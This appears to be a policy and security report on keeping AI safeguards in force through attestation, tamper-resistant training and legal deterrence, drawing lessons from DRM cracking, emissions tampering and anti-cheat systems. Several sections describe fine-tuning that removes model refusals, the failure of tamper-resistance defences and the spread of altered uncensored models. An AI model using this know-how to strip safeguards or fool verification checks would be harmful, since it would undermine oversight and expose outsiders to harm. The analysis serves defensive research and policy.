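Further training can remove a model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who wants an unchecked copy may therefore not need to alter a model themselves.

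Attestation can still be useful for open-weight models when the party being protected wants the check to work. A hospital that rents access to such a model could confirm that the hosting company is running the original version with the promised filter. The hospital would have no reason to evade the check by using an altered copy.

### Building permission into the weights

If a developer can't control every machine, it could try to make the model itself depend on permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a model that anyone could download but that would work properly only with a token from its owner. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. The user sends the owner a hash of each question, and the owner returns a token that is valid only for that question:

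- with a valid token, the answer is almost the same as the original model's
- without one, the answer is much worse

The owner sees only a hash, so it can refuse a customer who has broken the rules but can't tell whether a particular question is dangerous.

The simplest version would put a program in front of the model to check each token. Cheng and colleagues explain that anyone with the weights could delete that program and keep the model, much as crackers remove the checks from a game. The check therefore has to be built so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it also destroys the model's abilities.

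No existing method does this with proven security and at a practical speed for a large model. Scrambling the model's code slows it only slightly but has no proven protection against a determined attacker. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, has strong mathematical guarantees but typically makes the work 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Running the model in a TEE is faster, but its security then depends on hardware attestation again.

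Another approach keeps part of the model on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, but say researchers don't yet understand how much harder this becomes as the model and the hidden part grow.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that no version of OML can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Such a person could use the answers to build a replacement model. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of answers needed is at most proportional to

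(d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, and ε and δ are the error and the chance of failure that the copier will accept. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the formula's result. An owner who wants to prevent copying must therefore limit how many answers each customer gets, which also limits sales if the owner sells answers.

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, can detect unreported use of a model but doesn't stop anyone from running it. It trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors send fingerprint questions to public services. If a service gives the secret response and there is no matching report, the host has broken its promise and loses money.

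If a host hides 5% of its use, 100 fingerprint questions have a 99.4% chance of detecting it. Cheng and colleagues could add about 1,000 fingerprints to a model with little loss of ability. When they added 2,000 or fewer, at least half typically survived further training.

This approach, called "next-day security", detects a violation only after it happens. That may be enough for collecting payments from public services, but it does little to prevent misuse of a private copy, because inspectors can't query a model they can't reach and an anonymous user hasn't paid a deposit.

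### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model so that later changes either leave its refusals intact or damage its other abilities. If this worked well, an open-weight model could stay reasonably safe without check-ins.

In the latest broad test, models' safeguards mostly did not survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied nine types of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They searched for the most damaging attack settings but counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general ability test. This excluded models that would agree to harmful requests but were no longer capable enough to help much.

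After the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials with 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. Most made little difference. Two of them reduced the Llama models' ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about the level of random guessing, and still didn't prevent the harmful answers. A publicly released model with another defence did somewhat better, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But its ability score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

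The defences did better against much weaker tampering. After careful adjustment, one defence reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it reduced another model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences might therefore stop someone who tries briefly, but not someone who keeps trying.

Even training on harmless data weakened refusals, so a licensed customer could damage a safeguard by accident. Attestation would help by alerting the developer that the model's hash had changed, and the developer could then ask for a new safety test.

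Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between the inventors' results for these defences and those of other researchers. The inventors often describe models that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but in independent tests the best have lasted several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that lasted much longer might still not be much of an obstacle.

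Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, which Hossain and colleagues didn't test, looks more promising. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole areas of science can leave fairly durable gaps in a model's knowledge. One method that reduced knowledge relevant to biological weapons used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering doesn't seem to work well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests.

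An operator can't switch this safeguard off, because the model never learned the material, but they can supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues describe a model with little knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Adding that text would not change a hash of the model's weights.

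## Why users disable checks and when they accept them

Many operators who could defeat a check never try. A bank with a licensed AI model could hire a specialist to attack its own server, but it would risk its contract for little benefit. How long a check lasts therefore depends on the operator's motives as well as the technology.

An operator who considers only costs and benefits would remove a check when

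G > E + R + S + p × F

G is the gain from removing the check, E is the effort of removing it, R is the risk to the operator's own machine, and S is the value of any service the operator would lose. The last term is the chance of punishment, p, multiplied by its size, F. Nobody can measure most of these precisely, and the formula ignores people who follow a rule because they think it's right. But even rough values are useful, because the terms differ so much between a teenager with a pirated game and a hospital with a licensed model.

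### What people gain

Someone who removes a check can do whatever it was preventing, such as playing a game without paying, and also avoids the problems the check itself causes. Techdirt mentioned evidence that *Resident Evil Requiem* ran better with Denuvo bypassed, and suggested this might push even some buyers to use the bypass. In the comments, a reader who had paid for *Marvel's Midnight Suns* complained about its 14-day tokens and planned to wait for a crack. This is one anecdote, but the reader already owned the game, so a crack would not have saved them money.

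The company that designs the check controls part of what users gain by disabling it. If a check-in slows every answer, or shuts down a hospital's model during an outage, the hospital has a reason to remove it even if it supports the safeguards.

It's harder to reduce what an owner gains by disabling a check when the check protects other people but the owner pays for it. For example, owners of diesel pickup trucks pay to maintain controls that reduce the pollution everyone nearby breathes. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that some owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, while others want more power or better fuel economy, or like to customise their trucks.

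The EPA estimated that in about a decade, people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 of the larger diesel pickups, roughly 15% of all such trucks originally certified with controls. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides. For air quality, that is like adding over 9 million unaltered pickups to the roads.

These figures cover only the cases that the EPA investigated, and the agency warns against reading them as a national estimate. Its staff analysed sales records from 26 companies and assumed that each product sold went into one truck, though a few buyers may never have installed theirs. But the EPA counted only trucks that had lost their controls completely, and only sales it knew about, so the true total is probably higher.

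Some of the products also stopped the truck's diagnostic system from reporting that anything was missing, so the driver saw no warning light. Similarly, a verifier sees nothing wrong when an operator forges a report.

An AI model's refusals also mostly protect outsiders. A company that uses the model has to put up with the annoying refusals, even though it might not have suffered any of the harm they prevent.

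### Who does the work

One cracker may spend weeks defeating a game's protection, but everyone else only has to download a file. For nearly all users, the risk to their computers therefore matters more than the effort. Some players accepted the weaker Windows security that the 2026 bypass required. VGC reports that others were uncomfortable giving a hacker's software such deep access to their PCs.

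Those players could instead use cracks by voices38, which removed Denuvo from the game and left Windows security alone. Van der Sar says in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that this made the cracks popular. In September 2026, voices38 released five in one day. The risk seems to have affected which method some players chose more than whether they pirated games.

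Open-weight models that people have altered to refuse less show a similar division of labour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Other people had made 8,164 repackaged copies, many of them suitable for home computers, and three accounts produced 52% of those copies. The counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy.

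In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) looked at demand for altered models. His broader search found 8,608 collections of model files, which people had downloaded 43.1 million times by 9 September 2025. When he gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models, they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for a group of unaltered models.

One person can download many models, or the same model repeatedly, so the 43.1 million downloads overstate the number of people involved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unaltered model, alone had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Demand for altered models is therefore large, but a small part of the demand for open-weight models.

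*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an even higher count of 11,598 models. That count includes models that never had safeguards, so it is a weaker measure of how often people removed safeguards.

The number of altered models grew quickly when they became easier to make. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new ones a month before simpler software appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024.

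### What people lose

Someone who alters an open-weight model loses no service, because the developer wasn't providing one. An altered pickup still runs, often with more power. A pirate who cracks *NBA 2K27*, by contrast, can't use the modes that depend on 2K's servers.

A licensed customer could lose technical support, updates and access to the next model. How much this matters depends partly on the free alternatives. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stays that small, a customer that loses its licence but keeps an illicit copy will have a model no better than a free one within a year.

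The same gap limits the gain from attacking a licensed model in the first place:

gain = value of the licensed model without safeguards − value of the best free model without safeguards

A person who wants help that an altered open-weight model can already give has no reason to attack a bank's server.

### The chance of punishment

In 2020, the maximum US civil penalty for removing pollution controls was $48,192 per vehicle for manufacturers and dealers, and $4,819 for individuals. But a fine deters people only if they expect to pay it. If an owner saved $1,000 by removing the controls and had no other costs, the maximum individual fine would outweigh that saving only if the chance of paying it were above about 21% (1,000 ÷ 4,819).

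The EPA can't inspect millions of trucks, so it concentrates on the companies that make and sell the parts. In the few years before its report, it resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million products. Closing a seller cuts off new supply because sellers typically lock each copy of their software to one truck.

It would work less well for altered AI models, because anyone can copy them. 10a Labs reports that one of the three busiest repackaging accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its 936 models are still circulating. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to five other sites.

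The chance of punishment can also change for political reasons. On 21 January 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal cases over the sale of these emissions products. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The department had begun to argue that the Clean Air Act allows only civil penalties for this kind of tampering, though the EPA's career lawyers disagreed.

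In March a court ended the probation of the parts company Rudy's Performance Parts and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented it. Civil fines remain, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026), but they are now the only penalty for sellers who faced prison in 2025.

### Section 1201 and the Denuvo lawsuit

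The main American law on breaking copy protection is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. It generally forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and it also forbids distributing tools for doing so. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that Congress included some permanent exemptions and that the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years.

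Denuvo sued voices38 under this law on 14 September 2026 in a federal court in California. It couldn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement because it doesn't own the copyrights in the 26 games it lists. But the law lets anyone harmed by a violation sue, and Denuvo argues that cracks damage its business. Van der Sar believes Denuvo had never sued a cracker in an American court before.

The bypass group DenuvOwO disbanded within two weeks, reportedly because of the lawsuit, but the actual defendant, voices38, posted on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal."

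Denuvo didn't know who the game cracker voices38 was, so it asked three companies for information. Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, wouldn't share user data without legal backing, and Discord didn't reply (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*). Denuvo then asked the court for subpoenas.

Frank (2026) reports in *Denuvo gegen Voices38* that the judge questioned why Denuvo needed 46 requests to identify one person, and raised concerns about privacy. Denuvo cut the requests to nine, one for each account, and dropped its demands for payment data, transaction histories and login records. The court approved the narrower requests on 16 October.

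| Company | Date of reply | What Denuvo received |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 23 October | One page with the username of a deleted account, and no email address, phone number or IP address |
| Valve | 28 October | Records for seven Steam accounts, with seven email addresses and conflicting billing names |
| Reddit | 30 October | Eleven legal objections and no data |

Van der Sar reported in late November that none of this had identified voices38 (*Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*). Valve's records pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. One of the Steam accounts disappeared on the day the court approved the subpoenas. Denuvo asked for more time (until 15 March, according to Sobiraj) to pursue email providers, internet companies and cryptocurrency records. By then voices38 had released cracks for *Atomfall* and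 *Phantom Blade Zero*.

The lawsuit apparently scared off a group that Denuvo hadn't sued but did not stop voices38, the defendant. Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and voices38 evidently felt safe. Even without identifying voices38, Denuvo could get a default judgment, which would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed.

An AI developer already knows its licensed customers' names and addresses, so it could skip the kind of search Denuvo has been conducting since September. It would still have to prove that a customer had tampered with the model.

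### Would the law protect an AI safeguard?

Section 1201 covers an access control if getting to the work requires something the copyright owner authorizes, such as a password or key. A check-in that releases a key for encrypted weights fits this description fairly well. An operator who broke the encryption might therefore violate the law if copyright covers the weights. Whether it does is uncertain, because a training process, not a person, produces them.

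A trained refusal limits what a model will write, but a customer who lawfully holds readable weights can already open, copy and run the whole model. An ability isn't obviously a copyrighted work, so a developer may struggle to argue that Section 1201 covers refusals because they control access to some of the model's abilities. The same problem applies to a separate filter that screens answers. Section 1201 would therefore probably protect the lock on a model better than it would protect the safeguards inside.

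In 2023–24 the Copyright Office considered a petition for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported one for AI, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

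In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against a proposed section 1201 exemption for AI security research. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that the research didn't appear to involve section 1201. The researchers' difficulties came from the companies that ran the models, which could enforce their terms of service with or without that law. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

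The petition concerned models on online platforms, so the decision doesn't settle what happens when the model is on a customer's own machine. But it suggests that AI developers should rely mainly on contracts, which work best with customers who signed them and can be sued. Of the open models that Lin and colleagues traced to online services, at least 25.5% were used in ways that broke their licences.

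The Clean Air Act directly bans the removal of pollution controls, regardless of who owns the truck or whether anyone has infringed a copyright. A law could ban the removal of AI safeguards in the same way.

### The case against checks

Some people who object to checks have no interest in piracy or harm. A server that can block unsafe software can also block a competitor's software or enforce a price increase, and customers may struggle to tell which purpose a rule serves. Cheng and colleagues, for example, designed OML to let a model's owner both collect payments and turn away customers who break the rules.

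A developer of software for altering models told NPR that very few companies decide what AI may say. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. His concern is reasonable where refusals block lawful work. Experts told NPR that unrestricted models can help security researchers and help police simulate terrorist attacks. His argument is a weaker case for giving everyone a model that will help plan an attack, since the victims have no say.

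Public rules would partly address the objection about private power, but truck owners removed hundreds of thousands of pollution controls even though a government agency had set the limits under a law.

Each check-in also shows the developer that a particular machine is running and which software it has loaded, and a series of them could show when a customer installs updates or adds servers. An independent verifier could limit this disclosure by telling the developer only whether each machine had passed, but the developer would then have less evidence for investigating dishonest customers.

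Customers can lose a product they paid for if the server that checks it shuts down. If Denuvo stopped issuing 14-day tokens, every unaltered copy of the games that use them would stop working within two weeks, while cracked copies would keep running. A hospital could lose its AI system the same way if the developer went bankrupt. The contract could name another organisation to take over the verifier. Giving the hospital a permanent key would be simpler, but it would end the developer's control over the safeguards.

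### Hobbyists, criminals, states and companies

A hobbyist who disables a model's checks may gain only a chatbot that refuses less often. But doing so takes very little effort, there's no service to lose, and the chance of punishment is close to zero. Small changes in effort can therefore greatly affect how many people do it. The number of altered models rose from 89 to 338 a month after altering them became more convenient, with no obvious change in what people wanted.

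Criminals can gain much more. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended altered models, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. The purpose of the others was ambiguous. One online service that Lin and colleagues studied reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month. A penalty for removing a safeguard adds little to the punishment criminals already risk for fraud or hacking. Most of them probably leave licensed models alone because free models are good enough.

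States may care more about the difference between a free model and the best one, because a lead of several months can matter in espionage or war. They can also afford experts and laboratories, so $1,000 equipment is no obstacle. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from an American court, and section 1201 exempts authorised intelligence work by American agencies.

Check-ins look most promising for companies with contracts and reputations, which have the most to lose. But even these companies may cheat when the gain is large and detection seems unlikely. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to criminal charges over software designed to cheat emissions tests. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

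The engine maker Cummins later faced similar accusations. According to the EPA, the United States and California alleged that more than 630,000 Ram pickups with Cummins engines contained illegal software. Although the owners hadn't removed anything, the software made the pollution controls less effective in normal driving while helping the trucks pass the standard tests.

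## Where attestation has worked and why

Some attestation checks have withstood attack for years, even on machines whose owners had unlimited time to try to break the checks. Others have been partly broken but are still useful enough that companies keep using them. How well attestation has worked in online games, consoles, anti-cheat systems, phones, payment terminals and private AI services depends in large part on who has to pass the check and what that party loses by failing it.

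### Games that run on servers

Techdirt noted that the fan-run list of uncracked Denuvo games, which reached zero in April 2026, had always left out games that need an online server. A player who can't log in to such a game loses access to the whole shared world, as with the connected modes of *NBA 2K27*. Fans have written replacement servers for a few popular games, but that takes far more effort than removing a check.

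Activision recently moved another task in its *Call of Duty* shooting games to its servers. Some cheats let a player see opponents through walls by reading positions that the server has sent to the player's computer. Silva reports in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4 gets new anti-cheat upgrades* that the new game's server withholds an opponent's position whenever the player shouldn't be able to see that opponent. Activision doesn't need attestation to stop these cheats, because the positions they would read are no longer on the player's computer. But the server still has to send the positions of visible opponents, so this can't stop a cheat that helps the player aim at them.

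### Twelve years of the Xbox One

A console runs complete games on the owner's hardware, so its maker can't rely on servers to the same extent. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, starts from permanent code in its chip and is designed to run only software that Microsoft has approved. The owner is the party being checked, and if the check fails, the software won't run.

Earlier consoles had often failed to keep hackers out. According to Pure Xbox (2026), hackers broke the PSP, Sony's handheld console, while it was still on sale. Microsoft put unusual effort into securing the Xbox One, and its security director Dave Weston called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to Woods in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*.

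In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the Xbox One's chip that lets someone run unapproved software and decrypt games. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The protection had lasted more than twelve years, over 50 times the twelve weeks that a game publisher needs from Denuvo.

Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, but the damage is probably small. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use. Owners would presumably have to repeat the physical work on each console, whereas anyone can download an unlocked Denuvo game. The console's successor had been on sale for more than five years by then.

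### Anti-cheat checks on PCs

Activision can't stop PC owners from running whatever they like, but it can decide whom they play with. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), the two current *Call of Duty* games require a player's PC to have a TPM and Secure Boot, a feature that lets only trusted software load at start-up. Microsoft's servers verify these settings, because someone who has altered a PC can fake the result of a purely local check.

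Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail attestation have been limited to one matchmaking pool in each game. They can't play against console owners or people whose PCs passed, and friends who join their group are treated as failing too. Honest players get fairer matches by passing, and cheaters also have to pass to play against the people they want to beat.

The penalty is milder than a ban, which suits a check that honest players sometimes fail. Some versions of AMD's TPM software return an error until the owner updates the PC's firmware, and Activision has to wait for manufacturers to fix such faults. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) acknowledged that a local check could accept older firmware but said it wouldn't be secure enough.

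In June people claimed online that they could bypass Call of Duty's attestation check. Techopedia's *Call of Duty’s Big Anti-Cheat Battle* reported Activision's reply that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. If so, the bypass did little lasting damage, because a verifier can change what it accepts before the next match. Publishers have no such remedy when DRM is broken, since they can't recall unlocked copies of a game.

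It's hard to tell how much cheating the attestation check prevents. Activision (2026) says its anti-cheat system has kept the vast majority of matches free of cheaters, but that system includes many other measures, and the company is judging its own product. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 expands Ricochet anti-cheat* reported over 263,000 bans in part of one year, so many people were still trying to cheat.

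Some cheaters did not need to alter the PC's start-up software. They used devices that plug in like a controller and adjust the player's movements automatically, which a TPM can't detect. Activision instead looks for inhuman play and temporarily bans the players responsible. It reports that nearly two thirds of the players it banned this way came back without the devices.

### Phones and their leaked keys

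A banking app may run on a phone that its owner or malware has altered. Google offers Android developers a check called Play Integrity. The phone collects evidence, and Google's servers return a signed verdict on whether the app is unmodified, came from Google's store and is running on a certified device. Google (2024) announced that on newer versions of Android these verdicts would rely more on keys in the phone's hardware.

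Each developer decides what the phone's owner loses access to after a failed check. A bank could block a transfer but still let the customer see a balance. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) recommends graded responses of this kind and advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on any.

Elliott and Lynch, who both work at Google, report that apps with Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Some of that difference probably has other causes. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) found that most apps that use the check combine it with other defences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attestation.

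MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. Of 12,847 banking apps, 1,326 referred to at least one, but 1,005 of those referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either didn't need the check for anything essential or let customers in when it failed.

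That leaves 321 banking apps, or 2.5%, with any reference to Play Integrity. The sample includes many small and old apps, and popular apps were more likely to have moved to the new check. Still, most banks seem to manage without it. They can do so because their own servers hold the balances and can refuse a suspicious transfer whatever the phone reports. Apps rarely use hardware attestation directly either. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that only 0.98% of the keys that Android apps generate come with an attestation certificate.

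Phone attestation has also had trouble with its signing keys. According to Google (2019), manufacturers had to install a batch attestation key on every phone with Android 8.0 or later. Many phones share each key, which protects privacy because the key doesn't identify a single owner. But some manufacturers failed to protect their keys, as A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains, and anyone with a copy can make an altered phone look genuine. Google publishes a list of revoked keys. If 100,000 phones share a leaked key, revoking it makes them all fail attestation, even if only one owner has done anything wrong.

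A-SIT Plus, which makes software for verifying these attestations, cites reports that Google often revokes openly traded keys within days or a couple of weeks. Many sellers offer keys that are already useless. The security company Licel is less optimistic. Its *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company notices misused keys an average of two months before they would otherwise come to light. Licel sells this information, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but both accounts could be right. Google can spot a key used by thousands of people much sooner than one a careful fraudster uses on a few phones.

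A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are poorly suited to mass fraud because criminals would need a steady supply of them and phishing is cheaper. The keys are most useful to someone who controls the phone, such as an owner who has modified it. The operator of a licensed AI model has the same kind of control.

Google has responded by moving away from long-lived factory keys. Android 15 requires phones to support short-lived certificates that arrive over the internet, so a stolen one soon expires. Services can also use pinning, which GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends. The service stores one phone's key and later accepts evidence only from that phone, so an attacker can't use a key leaked from another phone.

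Apple's equivalent, App Attest, confirms that a genuine app holds a key in the phone's secure hardware. *I-HITL* (2026) points out that App Attest doesn't cover the operating system. A service that relies on it has to assume that the phone's owner hasn't removed Apple's restrictions, and can't check.

### Payment terminals

The card industry never expected the terminals in shops to be unbreakable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) aims to make fraud less likely and limit its consequences, and states that enough time and effort can defeat virtually any physical barrier. Laboratories therefore rate attacks by the time, skill and equipment they require, and many of the requirements set a minimum score for any successful attack. Approval of a terminal's firmware expires after three years.

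Terminals typically erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. A later version of the PCI Security Standards Council's standard, 7.0, exempts certain keys that a thief could extract only by destroying the part of the chip that uses them.

The shop is the party being checked, and it has a strong incentive to pass because it wants to take cards. It can also lose money after a security breach. When criminals altered PIN pads at the American bookseller Barnes & Noble in 2012, Digital Transactions expected the card networks to fine the bank that handled the company's payments, and the bank to pass the fine on to the company.

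Barnes & Noble discovered the tampering during maintenance and inspection, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Criminals had altered fewer than 1% of the PIN pads it inspected. IEEE Spectrum reported that 63 stores each had one altered pad, and that the company disconnected the pads in all 700 of its stores. In 2011, the craft chain Michaels replaced more than 7,000 pads after finding fewer than 90 altered ones, or about 78 replacements for each bad pad. Shops can afford this because a PIN pad costs little compared with a server that runs a leading AI model.

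Inspection worked partly because the shops wanted pads that hadn't been tampered with and the criminals had altered quite a few. If 90 out of 7,000 pads are altered, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about a 73% chance of finding at least one, assuming the alteration is visible. If only one pad is altered, the chance falls to 1.4%. Spot checks can reveal widespread fraud but will usually miss a single dishonest operator.

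Some shops now take cards on ordinary phones, which lack a card terminal's protections. For these phones, the PCI Security Standards Council calls for active attestation and monitoring. The payments company Adyen links its monitoring data to each installation of its software and can stop a transaction if it detects a threat. The phone can't complete a payment without Adyen's server, so the company can refuse each payment.

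### Private AI services

Apple, WhatsApp and Google offer AI services in which the user's device checks the company's server. Gloria Z describes the common design, in which a phone verifies an attestation from the server and then sets up an encrypted link to the trusted execution environment (TEE) inside it before sending a question. If the check fails, the phone should refuse to connect. The company wants to pass because it is selling privacy and would lose users if the check failed.

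The phone also needs an expected measurement to compare against. Companies publish their releases in a log that anyone can inspect, or let outsiders examine the code. A public log makes it harder to single out one user for a version that leaks their questions.

These services are too new to have a long record. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design. Gloria Z reports that the company identified incomplete measurements, such as those that omit a program's start-up settings, as an important source of vulnerabilities.

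A rogue employee could attempt the physical attacks of autumn 2025, and the guards work for the party being checked, as they would in a licensed deployment. But here that party's product depends on passing the checks honestly.

Privacy is also easier to attest than safety. An unchecked second copy of the model doesn't compromise privacy, because the phone encrypts questions so that only the TEE it has verified can decrypt them.

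### Seven conditions

The table lists seven conditions that seem to help attestation work, with one success and one failure for each.

| Condition | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier keeps supplying something the operator needs | Online games whose servers run the shared world | *Assassin's Creed II*, which crackers made to run without Ubisoft's servers |
| The operator gains by passing | Private AI services, which use the check to win customers | Diesel pickups, whose owners paid for other people's clean air |
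| Someone who wants the check to work guards or inspects the hardware | PIN pads at Barnes & Noble | Server chips open to TEE.fail, which the attacker can take home |
| Operators are few and identifiable | Retail chains, which their banks can bill for a breach | Denuvo's crackers, whom it has struggled to name |
| Each device has its own revocable key | Android phones that a service has pinned | Older Android phones that share a batch key |
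| The measured item is the property that matters | Xbox One, which checks for approved software | *Call of Duty* PCs that pass while a plugged-in device helps the player cheat |
| A limited delay is enough | Games that earn most of their money in twelve weeks | Secret Network, where one leaked key could expose every past transaction |

One pair of cases can't establish a condition, since the two systems differ in other ways. The fifth row is the weakest, because pinning is sound in principle but nobody seems to have published figures on how well it works in practice. Some conditions are also insufficient alone. Volkswagen, for example, was easy to identify and still cheated on emissions tests.

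### Which conditions can replace one another

Operators have a reason to cooperate if they need a service, gain from passing, or can be identified and taken to court. One of these reasons can often substitute for another. *Call of Duty* players can be nearly anonymous because the server controls access to opponents. A bank could be trusted with less supervision because it has a contract and a reputation. Volkswagen's case suggests that being identifiable is the weakest of the three reasons.

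Guards and inspections can substitute for strong hardware, and vice versa. The Xbox One could sit unguarded in people's homes for twelve years because its chip was so hard to attack. PIN pads are weaker, but shops can inspect them. When the operator is the suspect, though, either someone else has to inspect the hardware or it has to be as hard to attack as the Xbox One's.

When the operators are few and known, a verifier can keep a list of their machines and reject all others. This can partly make up for shared or leaked keys, but not for a key stolen from a listed machine.

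Attestation has to measure the right thing, because neither a secure key nor a fine helps against tampering that the hash doesn't reveal. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping the work on its own server, as Activision did with opponents' positions, or by monitoring behaviour, as it does with the plugged-in devices. Both methods need a server with access to what is happening, which customers with private data may not allow.

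How much delay is tolerable depends on the harm, so the designer of a check can't add that tolerance later. When some delay is acceptable, weaker hardware may be good enough, because the verifier has time to revoke a key and the bank to block a card. When a single lapse does permanent damage, as it could at Secret Network, it helps only to prevent the lapse or deter the operator from trying.

### Systems that nobody attacked

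The Xbox One's security record may owe as much to a lack of interest as to its engineering, because pirates and hobbyists had easier ways to get what they wanted. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that most of the console's games were also available on PCs, and that Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run homemade software.

As with Denuvo's slow years, a long record can't separate these explanations. Suppose that skilled people attack one console every year and have a 5% chance of success each time. Another console attracts a serious attack in only one year out of ten, but that attack has a 50% chance. Both have a 5% chance of falling in any given year, and both have the same chance of lasting twelve years:

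(1 − 0.05)^12 ≈ 54%

If the second console became worth attacking every year, it would last only about two years on average. An AI developer who copied its design because of its record could find it far less secure than expected. The Xbox One probably wasn't that neglected, since TweakTown mentions numerous failed attempts over the decade, but nobody knows how much effort went into them.

People could make a lot of money by breaking the other systems, so neglect by attackers can't explain why those systems survived. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* (Kicevski, 2026) puts the cheat economy at $8.5 billion. One seller of *Call of Duty* cheats charged up to £79.99 a quarter, according to *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters* (Parreno, 2026). At that price, 1,000 regular customers would bring in about £320,000 a year. Activision says it has pursued 375 resellers,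 and 30 sellers have closed. Card thieves and traders in phone keys also had financial motives.

All of these heavily attacked systems have had public failures or credible claims of them. They kept working because someone could fix the flaw, revoke the key or replace the machine, and because the losses in the meantime were bearable. This record of recovery is better evidence for a check-in than twelve years without a reported break, but only where the developer would find out about a break and could tolerate the harm done before then.

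## What the record predicts for AI deployments

Where a model runs mostly determines whether its developer could notice a break and limit the harm. The table applies the seven conditions from older systems to hosted models, licensed deployments, open-weight models and models that a state runs in its own facilities. When a model is hosted, the developer operates it, and a customer or regulator does the checking.

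| Condition | Hosted model | Licensed deployment | Open-weight model | State in its own facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
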